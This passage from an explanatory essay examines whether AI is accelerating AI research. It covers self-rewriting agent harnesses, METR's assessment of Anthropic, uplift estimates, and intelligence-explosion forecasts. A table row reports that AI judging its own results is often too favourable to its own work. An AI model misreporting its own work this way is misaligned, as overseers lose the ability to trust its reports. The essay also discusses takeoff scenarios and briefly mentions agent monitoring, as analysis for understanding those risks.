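2. That agent looks at records of its own failures and rewrites part of its harness, for example by giving itself a better tool for editing files.
3. The system tests the new version on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, where a fix counts if it passes the project's own tests.
4. If the new version still works, it joins the archive and can become the parent of later versions.

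The archive keeps versions that score worse than their parents, because a change that lowers performance may make a better one possible later. By the end, the system had more than doubled its score on SWE-bench, a gain of 30 percentage points.

The language model, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and accepting new versions never changed. All the gain came from a better harness around the same model, and there is presumably a limit to how much that can add.

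The designers had a good reason to hope for more than that. Rewriting a harness is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at rewriting itself. But a rising score doesn't establish this, because a system that tries enough changes and keeps the good ones will score higher even if it never gets better at thinking of changes.

*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), proposes a stricter test for compounding. It uses the term "improver" for the part of a system that proposes and selects changes. To find out whether the improver has got better, researchers should give the original and revised versions the same starting agent and equal resources, then compare how much each version improves that agent.

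Liu and colleagues describe two systems that researchers have tested in this way. In MetaRSI-v1, the revised improver raised the agent's score by 7.2 points in the next round, compared with 4.9 for the unrevised one. Over five rounds, the gains totalled 26.2 and 20.7 points. In AIDE², three runs with each improver ended at nearly the same score, 0.780 and 0.782, so the test was inconclusive.

The MetaRSI-v1 result is the better evidence for compounding, because the revised improver produced more improvement than the original. But the gains shrank over the rounds with both improvers, so a system can get better at improving itself while its progress slows. The comparison also leaves out the resources used to make the revision. The earlier model predicts shrinking gains for a loop below the threshold, though they could also mean that the remaining test problems were harder.

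### Which parts of research are automated?

AI has largely taken over the parts of research that have a known method and results that can be checked quickly. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published study from its code and data, the best score rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, after a researcher gave it a fairly vague instruction. Sol had to find suitable settings, choose the chips, start the training and check that it was running properly, which was skilled engineering work that used methods people had already developed.

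| Part of the work | What AI can do without help |
|---|---|
| Rerunning published experiments | Nearly everything in the standard test |
| Setting up training with known methods | Has done it for a smaller commercial model |
| Speeding up code | Beats skilled people on fresh code, adds little to well-optimised code |
| Searching for a method with a quick score | Can beat people, but the method may not work on large models |
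| Choosing the next experiment | Worse than a researcher who is choosing well |
| Inventing and proving a new training method | Far below the one published paper Epoch tested it against |
| Judging whether a result is sound | Unreliable, and often too favourable to its own work |

These results are mostly for released models, so they may understate what the companies' internal systems can do. They also don't measure how much the automated parts speed up a whole company, since its staff still have to do the rest of the work.

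Anthropic argues that what AI still lacks may not hold it back much, because breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress they could explain up to 2023 to two large changes, one of them the transformer. AI that did only the incremental work in those years would have missed that progress.

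The nanoGPT contest supports a view in between. Muon took real insight, but two of the largest improvements, about 30 per cent each, came from techniques that others had already published. An agent could make improvements like these without being original, if it could recognise which known idea would help and get it working. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 failed at roughly this when they tried to rebuild a published method, but it seems a much nearer goal than inventing the next transformer. Epoch plans to repeat its test and will need new papers each time, because the latest models have already learned the old one.

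## Is AI already speeding up the companies that build it?

To find out how much AI speeds up a whole company, researchers try to measure uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher or engineer gets done with AI than without it. They then have to work out how much of the extra work leads to better models. Estimates of uplift at Anthropic range from about 2 to 12, partly because people have counted different things.

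### Slower, but feeling faster

METR ran the best-known experiment on how much AI speeds up work between February and June 2025. It randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for, and timed the work. The developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, says they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

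The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, which are long out of date, so it no longer applies to current tools. The developers' misjudgement still matters, because companies often measure how much AI speeds up work by asking their staff. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI explains part of the misjudgement. If so, the staff of an AI company would be better judges, though perhaps not good ones.

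METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but doesn't trust the results. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They were probably the ones AI helped most, so the trial likely understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

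A newer study design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

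That is a large gain from one model to a later one, and it doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. But it comes from a pilot with a single task, and speeding up a script is the kind of work that suits AI best. The pilot also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, which is now hard to test because few people will work without it.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

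Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate uplift. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures, and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

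Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, presumably because the fixes, though useful, weren't worth four years' salary, so they didn't save the company four years of work.

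Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

> uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding. The total uplift is between 2.7 and 3 whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other work, such as thinking and planning. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would now spend only about a sixth of their time coding, and AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to produce so much code. If it is a good substitute, they would spend most of the day coding, and each hour would need to be only about five times as productive.

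The answer depends far more on the share of time. At 30 per cent the formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and at 70 per cent it gives 4.3. Kwa chose 50 per cent because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. Developers in the 2025 trial added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and Kwa's uplift to around 2. His central estimate was 2.5 for coding agents alone, and he noted that some METR colleagues disagreed with him.

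Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also doubted the poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt considered that equivalence very unlikely.

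Even if the fourfold uplift were real, Anthropic's research would speed up by less than fourfold, because experiments need chips as well as people. Greenblatt suggested that the pace of research is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same chips, an uplift of 2.5 would make research about 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of 4 would make it about 2.1 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. In April, Anthropic reported that AI's effect on its overall progress was well short of a doubling. By this formula, the true uplift was below 3.5, and the fourfold figure from the poll was too high.

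### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoided these conversions by measuring how fast the models were improving. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the METR staff didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

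METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The figure behind this comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
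|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

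METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's own figures the better guide. Some acceleration seems likely, since even the lowest result from the alternative analyses is slightly above 1. But the consequences for the self-improvement loop would be quite different at 1.4 than at 1.9.

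METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It thought other causes had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

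Earlier estimates were lower. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### How much can outsiders check?

Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is believable, because a list of a leading company's bottlenecks would be useful to its rivals.

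METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, which makes it harder for Anthropic to mislead readers by selective omission. But this doesn't let anyone else test METR's reading of the evidence, and METR wrote that much of the hidden material had "multiple plausible interpretations". The 1.9 figure is public, with its method and interval, but the 80 per cent guess rests largely on evidence that isn't public.

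The people involved also have a stake in the result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share listing in history. Investors might like evidence that its models are improving ever faster. But the same evidence supports calls to restrain the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress himself in September. It isn't obvious which way commercial interest would bias the numbers.

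METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. These ties are a reason to want a second assessment by someone else, but not a strong reason to disbelieve this one.

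METR has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the company had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

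### The company's own warning line

Anthropic's safety policy formally defines that danger as a threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than more compute or other inputs.

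In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that it believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that report.

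METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

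The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so it can hardly affect the danger. But readers of the August report could reasonably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company was still some way from 2.

### From twice the progress to ten times the work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by far more than that. Her reasoning has three steps:

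1. **From overall progress to software.** AI ability grows through training compute and through better algorithms. If compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
2. **From software to labour.** Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is unchanged, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. Squaring 2 and 3 gives an uplift of 4 to 9.
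3. **From starting to continuing.** Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that it must be about 10.

She means that Anthropic's researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Replacing each researcher with ten people would not achieve the same speedup, because the ten would have to divide up the work and coordinate.

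The first step is sound, but its result depends on how much software normally contributes to progress. If software and compute used to contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total pace. If software contributed 80 per cent, it has to improve only 2.25 times as fast. The 80 per cent figure may be closer to the truth, since Kaplan says better algorithms have dominated recent progress. The result also depends on the starting figure, which for Cotra is a full doubling. The table repeats her first two steps with METR's estimates. It counts only the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, and assumes that software and compute used to contribute equally.

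| Starting point | Speed-up due to AI | Software speed-up needed | Uplift needed, same experimental compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full doubling | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| METR's main figure, 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
| METR's figure for all developers, 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

With the all-developer figure, the uplift needed is close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code, and Anthropic's staff wouldn't have to be working extraordinarily fast.

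The squaring in the second step assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If they can do this less well, the uplift has to be higher. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, close to the estimate for US manufacturing, tripling the pace of software progress takes an uplift of about 23 instead of 9.

The third step is right in principle but very hard to quantify. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the returns to research are 1 and research effort normally triples every year. On those assumptions, six months at twice the old software pace would raise the uplift needed from 4 to 12, and six months at three times the old pace would raise it from 9 to 81. Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift anywhere near 81, so if the returns are that low, either the software speed-up was near the bottom of Cotra's range or AI labour didn't cause it alone.

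Cotra finds support for her figure in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say internal models now give them an uplift of about 12. This close agreement is weak confirmation, because self-reports were badly wrong in the 2025 trial and her calculation could easily have produced 3 or 23, so it could have matched a different report just as well.

### More chips for experiments

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges the assumption that compute for experiments followed its earlier trend. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly have more ideas to test. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, which is separate from the compute used for experiments.

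He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the resulting speed-up. Applying that split to the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI reduces AI's share to 44 per cent and gives research compute 36 per cent, so by this estimate neither explains most of the acceleration.

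Cotra's estimate would also be considerably lower with more compute. If researchers' output and experimental compute rise together, each needs to rise only as much as the software speed-up. Raising researchers' output 2 to 3 times could then achieve what she thought required raising it 4 to 9 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its records. The company can't train models or serve customers with chips it is using for experiments, so the increase may have been smaller than he assumes. If researchers' output had quadrupled but research compute had only doubled, AI's share of the acceleration would be 57 per cent instead of 44. METR saw internal data on Anthropic's compute use that might settle the dispute, but most of the relevant evidence isn't public.

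In a sense, AI also deserves credit for the extra chips, since the company would have had less reason to use them without it. That matters when estimating what would have happened without AI, but it doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, because the extra compute wouldn't be there.

### Did OpenAI speed up first?

A rival explanation gives AI's help with research a much smaller role. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread begun in 2024, responds to METR's assessment by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through a problem at length before answering. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

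Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much. Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from the same kind of training, which it adopted on a large scale a year later. If AI's help with research had caused a second doubling, the best models in the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. According to nostalgebraist, each company's rate of improvement has doubled only once.

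This is a serious objection to reading the 1.9 figure as a direct measure of the self-improvement loop. It fits METR's view that causes other than AI played a part in late 2025, but it doesn't explain why the faster pace has lasted. A new training method brings easy gains at first, and keeping up the pace after they run out takes more research effort. AI could be supplying that effort at both companies, in which case reasoning models started the acceleration and AI has sustained it. METR presumably had evidence about this, but Cotra notes that its reasons for crediting AI were redacted.

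There is less evidence about OpenAI. The hundredfold increase in the compute it uses to run coding models internally shows that its staff had come to rely heavily on them by July, but doesn't measure how much more work they got done. Bot Mutiny describes the three weeks that METR and Redwood Research spent inside the company as an examination of how OpenAI monitors its agents. The index scores suggest that OpenAI's models have improved at a roughly steady rate since 2024, and more slowly than Anthropic's since late 2025. If AI has greatly sped up OpenAI's research, the scores don't yet show a further acceleration.

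### Does a doubling put the loop over the threshold?

In their earlier calibration, Cunningham and colleagues put the loop's strength at 0.56, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's finding is compatible with that estimate, because a loop below the threshold can also double the pace of progress.

Suppose that every improvement in algorithms makes AI researchers better, and that this leads to a further improvement half as large. That one leads to another a quarter as large, then an eighth, and so on. The total comes to twice the original improvement. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, a loop of strength *f* therefore raises the pace of software progress, in the long run, by a factor of

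> 1 ÷ (1 − f)

| Strength of the loop | Long-run software progress, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 0.28 | 1.4 times as fast |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times as fast |
| 0.67 | 3 times as fast |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

The first three strengths come from the calibration and its variations. Cotra infers from METR's result that software progress is 2 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to a strength between 0.5 and 0.67. A weaker loop would produce the same speedup if growing training compute also makes the AI researchers better, which this formula leaves out. The main calibration therefore predicts an acceleration about as large as the one METR found. The finding is evidence mainly against the most pessimistic variations, unless reasoning models or extra research compute caused most of the acceleration.

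A tenfold increase in researchers' output wouldn't overturn the calibration either. The loop reaches the threshold if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 15 per cent. At that rate, a tenfold rise in effort takes about 16.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent, and the company's newest models are presumably further ahead. Research effort would also rise by much less than researchers' output, because experiments still need chips.

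The timing is another reason to suspect a stronger loop. The factors in the table build up over several generations of models, but Anthropic's pace seems to have doubled within about a year. AI's usefulness to researchers may have risen so fast that the loop is stronger now than its average since early 2025, as Cunningham and colleagues expected. METR's result surprised many people for this reason, and some have shortened their forecasts.

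One year of faster growth can't show whether the loop has crossed the threshold. If it is still below the threshold and its strength stops rising, Anthropic's pace of progress should level off at some multiple of the old one. The pace should keep climbing if the loop has crossed it, even while staff and chips grow no faster than before. To tell which is happening, METR would need to repeat its measurement on later models and publish it alongside the growth in Anthropic's research compute, which the company has so far kept private.

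## How fast and how far might a takeoff go?

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI would overtake human ability and whether one project could achieve this alone. Forecasters still disagree on both points.

### One sudden jump or many small advances

Yudkowsky expected an AI that could redesign itself to pass a threshold and then far surpass human level, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in which every 10,000 neutrons led to about 10,006 in the next generation, just enough for the reaction to grow by itself. His main evidence came from human evolution. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a similar layout, yet only humans have gone to the Moon, so fairly modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. He also argued that people had improved their tools and institutions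 while keeping the same kind of brain, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast the argument as a question about returns. Field, Douglas and Krueger explain in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the 2013 paper defined an intelligence explosion by whether effort spent on better thinking speeds up the returns on that effort. This is close to the growth condition that economists now try to measure.

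Hanson replied mainly by disputing that a takeoff could happen inside one project. He argued that progress mostly consists of many small improvements made in many places, which spread because firms copy, hire and buy from each other. He thought a capable AI would need a vast store of detailed knowledge more than one brilliant design, and that no single project could gather it much faster than everyone else. Farming and industry had both greatly sped up growth without giving one village or firm control of the world. But Hanson didn't expect the change to be slow. In a 2008 article he extrapolated from those two transitions and suggested that the world economy might come to double in somewhere between a week and a month.

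The evidence so far supports Hanson's view of who builds powerful AI. The leading models come from companies that spend billions of dollars on chips, data and staff, not from a small team with the right insight, and no leading company is far ahead of the others. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that he and others had written off Google DeepMind before its new models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its catching up would be surprising if better internal models already gave those two companies a self-reinforcing lead.

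Yudkowsky has a better case on what drives progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain in efficiency came from one design, the transformer, which counts against the view that progress comes mostly from small advances. But transformers also needed enormous amounts of text, as Hanson's emphasis on stored knowledge would suggest.

The central question is whether a company whose AI runs its own research could pull away from its rivals, and neither side has settled it yet. Hanson's argument depends on ideas leaking, and companies may get better at preventing that. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep the models best at coding and research for internal use. The most common reason was that selling such a model would help competitors. Others thought companies would need the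 revenue too much to hold a model back.

### Three years of progress in one

Tom Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the speed of a takeoff in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. They assume that the company gets no more chips after that and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

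The first input is how much faster software progress becomes at the start. Davidson and Houlden drew values between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They used a simple formula in which labour and chips matter equally, which gives a speed-up of about 15 times. In this formula, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8 times, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. In a survey, five researchers gave answers that correspond to a software speed-up of roughly 10 times. The median of 8 is lower than both estimates because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

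The second input is the returns to research, which determine whether the pace then rises (returns above 1) or falls (returns below 1). The model uses a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so either outcome is possible.

The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 calculations, and Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore cut the calculations needed by a factor of about 10,000. They also think AI could learn far more efficiently than people. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion seconds of experience in 30 years, far less data than a language model of that size would get. They added up such possibilities and allowed for 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements,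 each worth about a year of progress at recent rates. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork, and no one has observed gains on that scale.

In the model, returns fall steadily as software approaches its limit. If they start at 1.2, they drop below 1 only a sixth of the way there, measured in doublings. With every input at its median, the pace of progress peaks at only about 30 per cent above its starting value.

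The table gives the model's results. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall rate, to which chips and software contributed equally. The last column assumes no feedback, so software progress stays at its starting speed.

| Progress achieved | Time taken | Full model | Starting speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | A year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | A year or less | 18% | 17% |
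| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results depend almost entirely on the first input, the initial speed-up. Three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress, so a steady sixfold speed-up is enough, and about 60 per cent of the values that Davidson and Houlden allowed are above 6. Feedback raises the pace in some runs and lowers it in others, and these effects roughly cancel out over a year. Feedback matters much more for the four-month results, because no initial speed-up in the range could deliver ten years of progress in that time without it.

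The headline figure is therefore much more sensitive to a shortage of chips for experiments than to doubts about the loop. If that shortage caps the speed-up at just under six times, as the US manufacturing estimate implies, better software alone can't produce three years of progress in one year unless the pace then rises. But the model assumes that the company buys no new chips, and buying some would increase the pace.

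A variant in which AI's help builds up over five years gives a 32 per cent chance, rather than 18 per cent, of ten years' progress in one year. This variant also assumes higher returns and more room for improvement, so the gradual build-up alone doesn't explain the rise.

### How far would that take AI?

ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came three years after that. If systems that matched the best human researchers then improved by as much as AI did in either of those periods, they would be well beyond human level in many fields.

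Forethought also gives a more speculative picture of six years' progress, based on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. A company might go from 30,000 AI researchers who match top experts and think 30 times as fast as humans to 30 million who think 120 times as fast. Each of the 30 million would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. There is no accepted scale for such gaps, so this last figure is more an impression than a measurement.

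These estimates lie between two older positions. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote of an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that an explosion driven by software would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden thought 30 years of progress in one year would need a new kind of AI. Their model extends existing trends, so it can't represent that, or the possibility that current methods stop working soon after AI takes over the research.

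METR's assessment of Anthropic has since made Davidson think an explosion is more likely, but not overwhelmingly so. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that a given rise in AI ability evidently adds much more research labour than he had thought. He learned less about whether that labour can keep making progress when chips run short. A doubled pace of progress rules out only the most extreme bottlenecks, and a ceiling at several times today's pace would not be visible yet. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

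### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a faster takeoff. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Forethought's model gave roughly a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027*.

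The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the dates very little.

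Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, depending on which member of the group one asks.

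Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group is urging companies and governments to slow it, and hopes this will keep its own forecast from coming true.

METR's figures implied that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several other ways to date the superhuman researcher:

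| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
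| Run the group's full model and keep only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of the methods rely on data from the same company. If METR's lower figure for all developers is more accurate, several of the dates would probably move later together.

The February date is also weak because it rests only on runs that match a surprising result, and this selects runs in which AI research automates unusually fast. That selection is right if the model was sound and its settings were too cautious, but misleading if the model left out the real cause of the result, such as extra chips for experiments. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and came to no strong conclusion. A second filter, which required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, pushed the date later.

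Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli objects more strongly, mainly to the second milestone. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, so its result is not evidence of how quickly an excellent AI researcher could lead to AI that outdoes experts in law or medicine. People who expect that step to be slow usually cite a lack of data from outside AI research, which METR's result does not address.

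Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, whose author co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a reason to expect a short step from human-level to superhuman AI. Chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. The essay also gives reasons to expect a longer gap, including that data from human experts is better for reaching human level than for exceeding it. Games are also a favourable case, because a program can play itself millions of times and always learn who won, while law and medicine offer no equally convenient way to practise.

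Tadepalli also doubts the uplift figures behind some of the forecasts. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same method, that implies an uplift of about 1.3-fold. This understates the total uplift because it compares the latest AI with an earlier model, not with having no AI, but it is still hard to reconcile with the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report.

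### How well has *AI 2027* held up?

The scenario's predictions were specific enough for its authors to grade. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent, using data up to July. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the arrival of unreliable but useful agents.

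The average combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 per cent on a standard coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. AI's boost to software research, which matters most for a takeoff, was behind the prediction, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

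At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into one year. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The change over nine months reflects both rapid progress and how little anyone had measured the speed-up before METR's visit.

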